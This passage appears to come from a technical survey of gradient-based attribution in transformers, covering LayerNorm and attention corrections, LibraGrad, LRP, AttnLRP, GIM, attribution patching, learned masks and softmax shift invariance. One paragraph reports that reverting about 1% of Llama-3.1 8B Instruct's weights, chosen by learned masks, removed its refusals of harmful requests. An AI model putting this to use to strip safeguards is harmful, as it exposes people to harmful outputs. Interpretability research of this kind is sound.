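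In softmax attention, gradient×input does not add up to a fixed multiple of the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the total differs from the output by an amount proportional to the covariance between the attention scores and the values. For example, suppose a query of 1 attends to two tokens, one with a key and value of 1 and the other with a key and value of −1. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.76. If the query, keys and values all scale with the input, gradient×input adds up to 1.60, slightly more than twice the output.

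### The total that LayerNorm cancels

A token with three features, (4, 2, 0), has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.63. LayerNorm turns the first feature into 1.22. The table compares attributions for that output with and without "freezing" the standard deviation, which means treating it as a constant in the backward pass.

| | Feature 1 (4) | Feature 2 (2) | Feature 3 (0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
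| Gradient×input | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient×input, σ frozen | 1.63 | −0.41 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Drop in output when set to 0 | 1.93 | −0.19 | 0 | |

The plain gradient is accurate for small changes. Raising feature 1 also raises the standard deviation σ, which cancels most of the gain. But the gradient badly underestimates the effect of removing feature 1 entirely. Treating σ as a constant gives a much closer estimate of that effect, and doesn't change the estimate for feature 2.

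Transformers normalize each token separately, and researchers usually score a token by summing the attributions of its features. This sum is almost zero for every token along any path that enters a LayerNorm, so only the skip connection around the block carries a nonzero total back.

IG avoids the problem in theory because its attributions always add up to the change in output, but in practice it has to approximate an integral, and almost all of that integral comes from the part of the path near the baseline. With a baseline of zero, σ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, LayerNorm completes 99.9% of its change in the first 2% of the path, before the first point where a 50-step sum evaluates the gradient. Mehri and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps, the approximate attributions for LayerNorm vanish as ε goes to zero. On seven vision transformers, the sum of the 50-step IG attributions differed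 from the logit by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient×input.

### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues correct the backward pass one operation at a time and leave the forward pass alone, so the network's predictions do not change:

| Operation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Attention | Freeze the attention weights and send the gradient through the values only |
| LayerNorm | Freeze the standard deviation |
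| GELU and SiLU | Freeze the gate |
| SwiGLU | Halve the gradient of each branch |

These rules follow from a theorem about products. If both factors are FullGrad-complete, multiplying their gradients by any two numbers that add up to 1 makes the product complete. SwiGLU's branches are complete once their own gates are frozen, so LibraGrad multiplies each branch's gradient by ½. Attention weights are not complete because they come from a softmax, so LibraGrad multiplies their gradient by 0 and the gradient of the values by 1. It also multiplies the gradient of LayerNorm's denominator by 0, for the same reason. Each corrected operation is then complete, and the whole transformer is too, because chaining or adding complete functions gives a complete function.

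In a check on 100 images, the sum of FullGrad's attributions differed from the logit by an average of 11.0 across the seven transformers. With LibraGrad, the error was 0.0.

To test faithfulness, Mehri and colleagues removed image patches from most to least important and tracked the network's accuracy. The deletion score below is 100 minus the area under the resulting accuracy curve, so higher is better. The segmentation score measures how well a map matches the object's outline. AttCAT and GenAtt combine gradients with attention weights, and FullGrad+ sums FullGrad-style maps from every layer. All results are for the vision transformer ViT-B on ImageNet images.

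| Method | Deletion, plain | Deletion, LibraGrad | Segmentation, plain | Segmentation, LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 34.4 | 38.6 | 44.8 | 44.4 |
| AttCAT | 46.9 | 63.5 | 44.5 | 61.5 |
| GenAtt | 58.2 | 61.6 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 | 45.2 | 65.5 |

A random ranking scores 26.5 on deletion. The correction raises FullGrad+ by almost 19 points but adds little to GenAtt, which already relies heavily on attention weights. On average across the seven other transformers, which include versions of CLIP, DeiT3 and BEiT2, the correction raises FullGrad+ from 40.6 to 64.2 and gradient×input from 30.7 to 45.1.

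The eight architectures in the study also include MLP-Mixer, which has no attention and exchanges information between patches through dense layers. Mehri and colleagues report that LibraGrad improves explanations for this model too, and conclude that the core problem is unbalanced gradients rather than attention itself.

Their ablation on a model called EVA2-S supports this. Each row leaves out part of the correction to FullGrad+:

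| Left out | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 |
| GELU/SiLU rule | 71.6 |
| Bias attributions | 71.5 |
| SwiGLU rule | 67.0 |
| Attention rule | 65.2 |
| Attention and LayerNorm rules | 61.2 |
| LayerNorm rule | 49.9 |
| Everything | 48.0 |

Correcting LayerNorm matters most by far. Correcting the gates of GELU and SiLU hardly matters, probably because they are usually close to 0 or 1, where they barely change. Without the LayerNorm rule, adding the attention rule lowers the score from 61.2 to 49.9, so correcting one layer type can make a map worse if another remains uncorrected.

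LibraGrad made some gradient-based methods score worse, so the paper's claim that it "universally" improves them is too strong. On MURA, a dataset of X-rays, it lowered the deletion score of gradient×input on ViT-B from 25.5 to 21.6. On a larger model, DeiT3-H, it lowered the segmentation score of a Grad-CAM variant from 60.3 to 46.7.

### The LRP route

Ali and colleagues had already introduced the rules for attention and LayerNorm in 2022, starting from LRP. They rewrote gradient×input as an LRP rule, which let them check at every layer whether the relevance coming out equalled the relevance going in, and found that it did not for attention and LayerNorm. They therefore treated the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, which turns both operations into linear layers that LRP can handle. In code, this takes a few calls to a function that blocks the gradient, followed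 by ordinary gradient×input.

They tested each rule by starting from an empty input, adding tokens from most to least relevant, and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A larger area indicates a better explanation.

| | Film reviews (SST-2) | Emotion in tweets | Digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
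| LayerNorm frozen | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

As with LibraGrad, most of the gain comes from LayerNorm.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its steps:

1. Half of the relevance of an attention output goes to the values and half to the attention weights A.
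2. The weights pass their relevance R back through the softmax to the attention scores Z by the rule Zᵢ(Rᵢ − Aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).
3. Half of each score's relevance goes to the query and half to the key.

You et al. describe these rules as conserving relevance, but the softmax step does not always conserve it. If all the attention scores are 0, the formula passes back no relevance, however much the weights received.

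Researchers now implement most of these rules as small changes to the gradient. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), for instance, replaces an activation a with ½a + ½sg(a), where sg keeps the value but blocks its gradient. This halves the gradient without changing the activation's value.

Edin and colleagues compared AttnLRP with older methods on language models by measuring how far the output fell when they removed the tokens each method ranked highest. For Llama-3.1 8B answering yes/no questions, AttnLRP scored 0.61, compared with 0.39 for gradient×input and 0.40 for integrated gradients.

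Their method, GIM, combines halved products and frozen normalization with a change to the softmax. On the same questions, it scored 0.69 with Llama-3.2 1B. It scored 0.45 without halving and 0.36 without frozen normalization. With Qwen-2.5 3B, leaving out the halving cut the score from 0.61 to 0.18, while leaving out frozen normalization raised it to 0.67. So LayerNorm, which dominated in the vision results, does not dominate in every language model. Products may matter more in models with a gated MLP in every block.

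### State space models

Mamba and similar models have no softmax attention, but they also multiply functions of the same input. In simplified form, they update a hidden state h and compute an output y at each step:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ
yₜ = cₜhₜ

In Mamba, the coefficients a, b and c depend on the current input. If b and c are proportional to xₜ and the state starts at zero, the first output is proportional to x₁³, so gradient×input assigns x₁ an attribution of three times that output.

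MambaLRP, an extension of LRP to these models, treats the coefficients as constants. An earlier input xₛ then contributes cₜ · aₜ · … · aₛ₊₁ · bₛ · xₛ to the output, and these contributions add up exactly to the output if the state starts at zero. The product of the a's can still make early inputs look unimportant, but here it measures how much of the input's original contribution remains in the state. Because the coefficients are held constant, an input gets no credit for opening or closing a gate.

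### DAVE

Freezing can also reduce noise. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write every layer of a vision transformer as a linear map that depends on the input, F(X) = L(X)X + B. By the product rule, its derivative has two parts:

- the **effective transformation** L(X), which the layer applies to this particular input
- the **operator variation**, which describes how L itself would change if the input changed slightly

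The function f(x) = x · (1 + 0.01 sin(1000x)) shows why operator variation can be a problem. The effective transformation always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, but for inputs near 1, the operator variation swings between about −10 and 10 and dominates the gradient. Multiplying the effective transformation alone by x gives exactly f(x).

For attention, LayerNorm and GELU, dropping the operator variation amounts to the same freezing as in LibraGrad. But the resulting maps still show a grid, because the network cuts every image into the same square patches. DAVE removes it by averaging over 50 altered copies of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees and slightly noisy:

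DAVE(X) = X · average of τ⁻¹[W(τ(X + noise))]

W is the effective transformation of the whole network, τ rotates the image, and τ⁻¹ rotates the map back. The object ends up in the same place every time, while the patch grid is at a different angle each time and averages out.

Wróbel and colleagues tested localization with the grid pointing game, counting how often the highest-scoring point fell in the correct region. The table gives percentages for three vision transformers. Chefer-LRP is an earlier method that combines LRP with attention maps.

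| | ViT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 32.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| IG | 39.9 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

SmoothGrad barely improves on gradient×input, so averaging over noise alone cannot explain DAVE's lead. But the comparison omits LibraGrad, so it does not separate the benefit of freezing from that of averaging over rotations. DAVE came third on ViT-B when Wróbel and colleagues measured the share of attribution inside the object's bounding box. It scored 78.6%, behind Chefer-LRP at 80.8% and LeGrad at 80.1%. LeGrad sums each layer's gradients with respect to its attention maps.

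DAVE's maps were also the most faithful when the researchers removed pixels from least to most important, because the class probability fell more slowly than with the other methods. This test checks whether low-ranked pixels are unnecessary, which matters for a method that deliberately smooths its maps, but it doesn't check whether the fine detail among the high-ranked pixels is right.

### Correct totals and wrong attributions

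LibraGrad and LRP are both designed to produce attributions that add up to the output, on the assumption that this makes them faithful. A map can also be made to add up to the output by dividing it by its sum and multiplying it by the logit. If the sum and the logit are positive, this rescaling changes neither the ranking of the inputs nor the score on any deletion test that uses only the ranking. LibraGrad's better deletion scores must therefore come from changing the relative weights of some paths through the network.

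Mehri and colleagues' measurements show that the two properties are only loosely related. "Error" below is the average distance between the sum of the attributions and the logit.

| | EVA2-S, error | EVA2-S, deletion | CLIP-H, error | CLIP-H, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 8.9 | 32.3 | 1.3 | 31.4 |
| Ali and colleagues' LRP | 1,233.1 | 48.0 | 15.4 | 34.4 |
| AttnLRP | 2.2 | 63.5 | 2.9 | 46.7 |

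On both networks, the 2022 version of LRP has a much larger error than gradient×input but a better deletion score. Its very large error on EVA2-S may come from that network's SwiGLU layers, since the 2022 rules do not correct for the double counting in those layers.

FullGrad+, the best method overall in the LibraGrad study, is not complete either. It adds up the attributions from every layer, so in a two-layer linear network without biases they total twice the output. Ali and colleagues found a similar mismatch on MNIST, where the totals from gradient×input were almost anticorrelated with the network's output. The method still scored 0.942, nearly as good as the 0.948 of their conserving method.

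Conserving methods can also perform worse than simpler ones. On ViT-B, LibraGrad's version of gradient×input had a deletion score of 38.6, below the 44.6 of raw attention weights, which aren't designed to add up to the logit. When Edin and colleagues explained Qwen-2.5 3B's classifications of tweet sentiment, removing the tokens ranked highest by gradient×input (0.73) or DeepLIFT (0.75) had more effect than removing those ranked highest by AttnLRP (0.66).

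Completeness also leaves open how to divide the total. You and colleagues take the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which is 24, and apply AttnLRP's rule of splitting relevance equally between two factors:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Drop when deleted alone | 24 | 24 | 24 | |

Both sets of attributions are complete, but the order of multiplication determines which input gets the most credit. This is the same failure of implementation invariance that affects DeepLIFT. You et al. confirmed it with two attention networks without softmax that shared weights and computed the same function of small MNIST images in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Their IG maps were identical but not faithful, with a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of deleting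 single pixels.

Which of the two LRP variants performs better depends on the test. On film reviews classified by the language model BERT, freezing the attention weights gave attributions that correlated better with the effects of deleting single words, at 0.52 against 0.22 for AttnLRP. In a second test, You and colleagues removed words cumulatively, either least relevant first or most relevant first. AttnLRP separated the two orders slightly better, at 0.83 against 0.79, and a ranking based on the single-word deletions scored 0.78. The choice between the variants therefore depends partly on whether the question concerns one word or many, and partly on whether the explanation should cover the attention weights, since freezing them removes their influence from the attributions.

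## How attention and redundant components hide influence in language models

Researchers who study language models often want to attribute a model's output to internal components as well as to input words. They might ask which parts of a model make it continue "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". The components can be attention heads (the parallel attention units within a block), MLP neurons, or the connections between them. Researchers call the set of components responsible for one behaviour a circuit.

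Searching for circuits with gradients takes little compute, but it can miss components whose function is duplicated elsewhere in the model. Removing components one at a time can miss them too.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

**Activation patching** measures a component's effect directly. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as the one about Barcelona, and on a reference prompt about Beijing, then reruns the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the reference run. The effect is the resulting change in the output z, which could be the logit for "Spain" minus the logit for "China".

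Activation patching takes a separate run for every component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt.

**Attribution patching** estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

(n_reference − n_clean) · ∂z/∂n

Here n is the component's activation, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Apart from the sign, this is gradient×input with the reference activation as the baseline, so it has the same problem with saturation. A variant, edge attribution patching, scores the connection between two components by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

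### Why attention scores lose their gradient

Let a be an attention head's scores, s the weights that the softmax computes from them, and gₖ = ∂z/∂sₖ the effect of raising weight k while leaving the other weights alone. Raising the score aⱼ raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)
∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sⱼsₖ for every other position k

The chain rule combines these into

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ sⱼsₖgₖ

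The weights sum to one, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of the other weights, and the gradient simplifies to

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term compares position j with another position k. The term is close to zero if k receives little weight or if the two positions carry similar values, which makes gⱼ ≈ gₖ. When all the strongly attended positions carry similar values, every term is small and the gradient nearly vanishes.

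Take a head with scores (4, 4, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), and let z be its output. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, so z = 0.991. The gradient for the first score is

0.495 × [0.495 × (1 − 1) + 0.009 × (1 − 0)] ≈ 0.0045

If the attention score for the first position falls, the softmax moves most of the lost weight to the second position, which carries the same value. Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair. Earlier studies found other forms of self-repair, such as backup heads that take over a task when researchers remove the head that normally performs it.

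Edin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gradient, which is small when each position outside the redundant group has a tiny weight. This guarantees little in a long text, because many tiny weights can add up. For example, suppose two positions with value 1 have weights of 0.25 each, and 1,000 positions with value 0 share the remaining half. The gradient for the score of each position with value 1 is then 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

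### The fixes in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues had already corrected two failures of attribution patching with a method called AtP*. One is saturated attention, which hides influence even without redundancy. For example, with attention scores (4, 0, 0) and values (1, 0, 0), the gradient predicts that setting the first score to 0 will lower the output by 0.14, but the actual drop is 0.63.

AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

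The other failure is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true effect. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute estimates. In a 36-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, and the average is about 0.31.

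Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters, treating the results of activation patching on single components as ground truth. Recomputing the softmax recovered many queries and keys that plain attribution patching had missed. Blocking layers recovered a few important neurons, including one whose direct effect was 12 times its total effect. Blocking helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They recommend using the estimates to select the highest-ranked components, then checking those with activation patching.

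### GIM

AtP* tries to predict what happens when one component changes. GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, tries to predict what happens when several interacting components change together. It makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the model's predictions alone:

- **Softmax temperature:** it computes the softmax gradient as if the scores had been divided by a temperature T, usually 2.
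- **Normalization:** it freezes the standard deviation in normalization layers.
- **Products:** it halves the gradient where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and where the two branches of a gated MLP meet.

The last two changes are the corrections for normalization and double counting used by LibraGrad and LRP, but the temperature is new. A higher temperature flattens the weights, so positions outside the redundant group get more weight and the differences gⱼ − gₖ no longer all vanish. At T = 4, the weights in the example become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the gradient for the first score rises from 0.0045 to 0.42 × 0.16 ≈ 0.066. Differentiating softmax(a/T) also introduces a factor of 1/T, which reduces the gradient to 0.016, still more than three times the original.

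Whether this helps depends on what changes. Suppose the scores (4, 4, 0) come from a query of 4 and keys of (1, 1, 0). The table compares the actual drop in the head's output with three estimates. The GIM column uses only the temperature change, with T = 2 and the factor of ½.

| Set to zero | Actual drop | Plain gradient | GIM's softmax | AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.324 | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.324 |
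| First key | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| First two keys (estimates added) | 0.324 | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.017 |

AtP* is exact for the query and for a single key, but adding its estimates for the two keys misses nearly all of their joint effect. GIM's softmax gets closer to the joint effect than the plain gradient, but gives the first key almost seven times the effect it has alone. GIM's approach is more sensible for queries than for single keys, because the query affects all the scores at once and replacing it is already a joint change.

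### How well GIM works

Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in real models by selecting attention patterns that matter for the output, put noticeable weight on at least two positions, and have nearly equal gₖ at those positions. Every input contained such patterns, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In plots for Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking task, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The temperature-adjusted gradient matched this joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

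These results confirm that the mechanism exists and that GIM partly corrects for it. They are weaker evidence of how much the mechanism matters overall, because the selection rule picks exactly the patterns in which the theory predicts self-repair.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark provides a broader test. It keeps a model's highest-ranked connections, replaces the others with activations from a reference prompt, and measures how strongly the resulting circuit prefers the right answer to a wrong one, as a fraction of the full model's preference. Plotting this fraction against circuit size gives a curve. The performance score is the area under the curve, and the distance score is the area between the curve and 1, which is zero if the circuits match the full model's preference at every size. The averages below cover eleven combinations of model and task.

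| | Performance (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same with IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

A performance score above 1 means that the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model, because they leave out components that work against it. GIM seems better at telling helpful components from harmful ones. On the distance score, where researchers rank components by the size of their effect and ignore its sign, GIM only ties with IG. Edin and colleagues object that the distance score penalizes a method for correctly finding harmful components, but a circuit that favors the right answer twice as strongly as the full model is not an accurate copy of it either.

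Ablations in the GIM paper suggest that correcting for attention self-repair explains little of the method's success. In tests that removed the input tokens GIM ranked highest, the full method scored an average of 0.67 across five models and six datasets. It still scored 0.66 without the temperature change, while leaving out either of the other two changes lowered the score much more. The temperature change did help in some cases, such as hate speech detection with Qwen-2.5 3B, where leaving it out lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.50. These ablations concern input tokens, so the temperature change could still matter more for finding circuits.

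### Learned masks

Another approach is to learn which components a model can do without. In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, introduced a method that gives every component a score and trains the scores by gradient descent, while the model itself stays fixed. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
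2. Turn each score sᵢ into a mask value αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is the sigmoid function and c is a constant that makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's activation set to αᵢ times its own value plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on the reference prompt.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the output.

For example, scores of (2, 1, −1, −2) with a budget of 2 give mask values of 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Every step changes many components together, so the scores reflect joint effects. They rank the components for a whole task but do not add up to the output, since adding 10 to every score would leave the masks unchanged.

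Arora and colleagues compared this method with gradient methods on the same benchmark. The table gives validation results for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, averaged over twelve model-task pairs. Compactness is the share of examples on which the circuit still favours the right answer, averaged with more weight on small circuits. RelP is a version of LRP that freezes the attention weights.

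| Method | Performance | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with attention unfrozen | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Activation patching, one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Activation patching does worse here than IG, GIM and AttnLRP, although it measures each component's effect exactly. Measuring single effects perfectly is therefore not enough to find a good circuit, because that involves removing many components at once. AtP*, which aims to estimate single effects, scored within 0.03 of plain AtP in the eight settings where Arora and colleagues ran both. Both methods rank components by the size of their effect, which lowers their performance scores because the score is higher when harmful components are left out.

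The comparison also supports the doubts about GIM's temperature. The version of AttnLRP that Arora and colleagues used halves the same products and freezes normalization but leaves the softmax gradient unchanged, and it scores the same as GIM. They also found that the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned masks mainly on MLP blocks and ranked attention heads similarly. This makes it unlikely that vanishing attention gradients are the main reason these methods fail.

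Learned masks lead by the most on circuits made of individual connections. On the benchmark's secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 for performance, and the next-best entry scored 1.95. But Matryoshka Attribution trains directly on the preference for the right answer that this score measures, and a score of 5.6 means that its circuits exaggerate this preference several times over. For compactness, its standard version averaged 0.83 on the validation set, below IG's 0.93. Choosing small budgets more often during training largely closed that gap.

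Arora and colleagues looked for the weights that make the chat model Llama-3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests. They tested each selection by returning 1% of the model's weights to their values before chat training. When the weights were selected with learned masks, the model stopped refusing and its instruction-following score fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. With a gradient-based selection, the score fell to 47.5. The instruction-following test was not used to train the masks, so this is better evidence that they can separate one behaviour from others.

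### The dispute over freezing attention

LibraGrad, RelP and Ali and colleagues' version of LRP all freeze the attention weights. Edin and colleagues object that this may discard crucial information. A method that freezes the weights can show what a head copied, but not why the head attended to that position. In the example with a query of 4, replacing the query lowers the output by 0.324, but such a method gives the query and all the keys an attribution of zero.

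On the benchmark, unfreezing attention alone raised RelP's average performance score only from 0.72 to 0.85, and the effect varied widely between models. In one task, the model must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Here, unfreezing raised the score from 0.25 to 1.41 with GPT-2 but lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 with Llama-3.1 8B. AttnLRP, which also halves the products inside attention, averaged 1.32. This suggests that the gradient through the attention weights is useful mainly once the double counting is gone.

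Freezing can still be the better choice for some questions. In a test by You and colleagues, it beat AttnLRP at estimating the effect of deleting a single word. It also suits anyone who wants to know which content reached the output, given where the model attended.

### Redundancy in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied redundancy in transformers small enough to test every component. Each had four layers and 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLPs) and learned to either reverse or sort a list of numbers. Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, then compared the ranking with the drop in accuracy on longer lists after removing each component.

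The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten training runs. In the sorting networks, gradients tended to overrate heads in the second layer, which Ye calls "gradient bloats", and underrate heads in the last layer, the "hidden heroes".

Removing a single bloat from a sorting network lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a network's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points, 14 times as much. This ratio overstates the interaction because it compares the joint drop with the average single drop instead of their sum. If a network had two bloats, their separate effects would add up to 6.2 points, and the joint drop would be about seven times as large. Results also varied widely between networks. In one, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14. In another, the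 single drops averaged about zero, but removing the bloats together lowered accuracy from 73% to zero.

The name "bloat" is therefore misleading for the sorting task. These components look unimportant only when removed one at a time, and their high gradient ranking arguably reflects their joint importance. In attention self-repair, by contrast, the gradient is small too. The results can differ because Ye measured gradients with respect to weights, a common guide for pruning networks, rather than using attribution patching. The study shows that redundant components can have small individual effects but a large joint effect, but its correlations are weak evidence of how well attribution patching works in large language models. Ye expects the mismatch to be worse in larger models but did not test any.

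### Should a redundant component count as important?

Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. The prisoner would survive only if both soldiers were stopped, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither is responsible.

Both tests are correct, and which one matters depends on the goal. An engineer who wants to delete one attention head to save computation needs to know its single effect. But deleting every head with a small single effect could cause the kind of collapse that Ye observed. Someone who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour has to find all the components that can produce it, including the backups.

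A search for the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour can miss components that influence the full model. When two components are duplicates, the circuit needs only one of them, so the search may rank the other low even if it contributes when the full model runs.

Choosing which components to test jointly is difficult. A model with n components has 2ⁿ possible groups, and any group that contains one essential component will have a large joint effect, even if the rest do nothing. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects helps. For the car detector's two wheels, the single effects add up to 0 but the joint effect is 1, which reveals the redundancy. If an essential component were paired with an idle one, the single effects would be 1 and 0, and their sum would equal the joint effect of 1.

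GIM avoids the choice by assuming that any change affects all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, because the number of paths from an early component to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth, and nobody knows in advance which scores a given change will affect. Until a method can estimate which scores those are, researchers can use gradients or learned masks to find likely duplicates, then report the effects of removing each one alone and all of them together.

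## How the classification layer changes the explanation

Saturation, noise, products and redundancy all distort the signal between the input and the logit, but another problem arises at the logit itself. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a component shared by all the logits can be large and still have no effect on the prediction. A method that explains a logit perfectly will explain that component too.

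### Adding the same quantity to every logit

Take a classifier with two classes, boat and car. The probability of "boat" is

p = e^(z_boat) / (e^(z_boat) + e^(z_car)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_boat − z_car))

so it depends only on the difference between the two logits. Adding any function g(x) of the image to both logits leaves that difference alone:

(z_boat + g) − (z_car + g) = z_boat − z_car

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image x. Researchers call this property the shift invariance of softmax, and it holds for any number of classes. The cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for the correct class, also stays the same. But the gradient of each logit with respect to the image changes from ∇z to ∇z + ∇g.

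The table shows three versions of one classifier, applied to a photograph in which two features, hull and sky, both have the value 1.

| Version | Boat logit | Car logit | Probability of boat | Gradient×input, hull | Gradient×input, sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2·hull | 0 | 88% | 2 | 0 |
| 5·sky added | 2·hull + 5·sky | 5·sky | 88% | 2 | 5 |
| 3·hull subtracted | −hull | −3·hull | 88% | −1 | 0 |

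Adding 5·sky makes the sky look like the main evidence for a boat, although the added term cannot affect the decision. Subtracting 3·hull makes the hull look like evidence against a boat. IG with a zero baseline gives the same scores here, and LRP and Grad-CAM have the same problem whenever they start from a logit. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) treats the change in size and the change in sign as two separate distortions, but both come from the same invariance.

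### Why logit gradients look sensible anyway

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that g can be any function. Someone could therefore make the logit gradients look like almost anything without changing the classifier. This raises the question of why the gradient maps of ordinary networks often highlight the object.

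Srinivas and Fleuret treat e^(zᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, as the probability density of seeing image x together with class i. Bayes' rule then gives the softmax formula for the probability of the class given the image. On this reading, the logits define an implicit model of the images, and the gradient of the boat logit shows which changes would make the image more typical of boats. Adding the same g(x) to every logit changes the density this model assigns to each image, but not the class probabilities given the image. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that gradient maps look structured because the implicit model happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

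The researchers tested the idea by training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 in four ways, including score matching, anti-score-matching and a variant that only penalizes large gradients. Score matching pushes the logit gradients towards those of the real data's log-density, and anti-score-matching does the opposite. To judge the implicit models, the researchers generated images by following each network's logit gradients uphill and measured how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

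| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks were also best at identifying pixels that could be removed without hurting accuracy. They identified these pixels for the ordinary network better than its own gradients did.

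The results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The gradient penalty produced the most recognizable images without modelling the data, so smoother gradients may be enough. The ordinary network's implicit model also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which is unexpected if that model resembles the data. The algebra holds whether or not the hypothesis is right. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier's decisions. They also recommend scoring deletion tests by probability or accuracy, because a shift can change the logits there too.

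Training is unlikely to produce an arbitrary g. With plain gradient descent, one example changes the last-layer weights of class k in proportion to pₖ − tₖ, where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These changes sum to zero over the classes, so the average weight vector stays at its initial value. But the loss does not remove a shared component that is already there, and optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately, can introduce one.

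### Which output to explain

One remedy is to explain an output that the shift cannot affect. For the probability of class c, the chain rule gives

∇p_c = p_c · (∇z_c − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ)

Adding the same ∇g to every logit gradient does not change the gradient of the probability p_c, because the probabilities pₖ sum to one and the two copies of ∇g cancel. The gradient of the log-probability differs only in lacking the leading factor p_c, so it does not change either.

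Both gradients shrink when the network is confident. With two classes, the formula becomes

∇p = p(1 − p) · (∇z_boat − ∇z_car)

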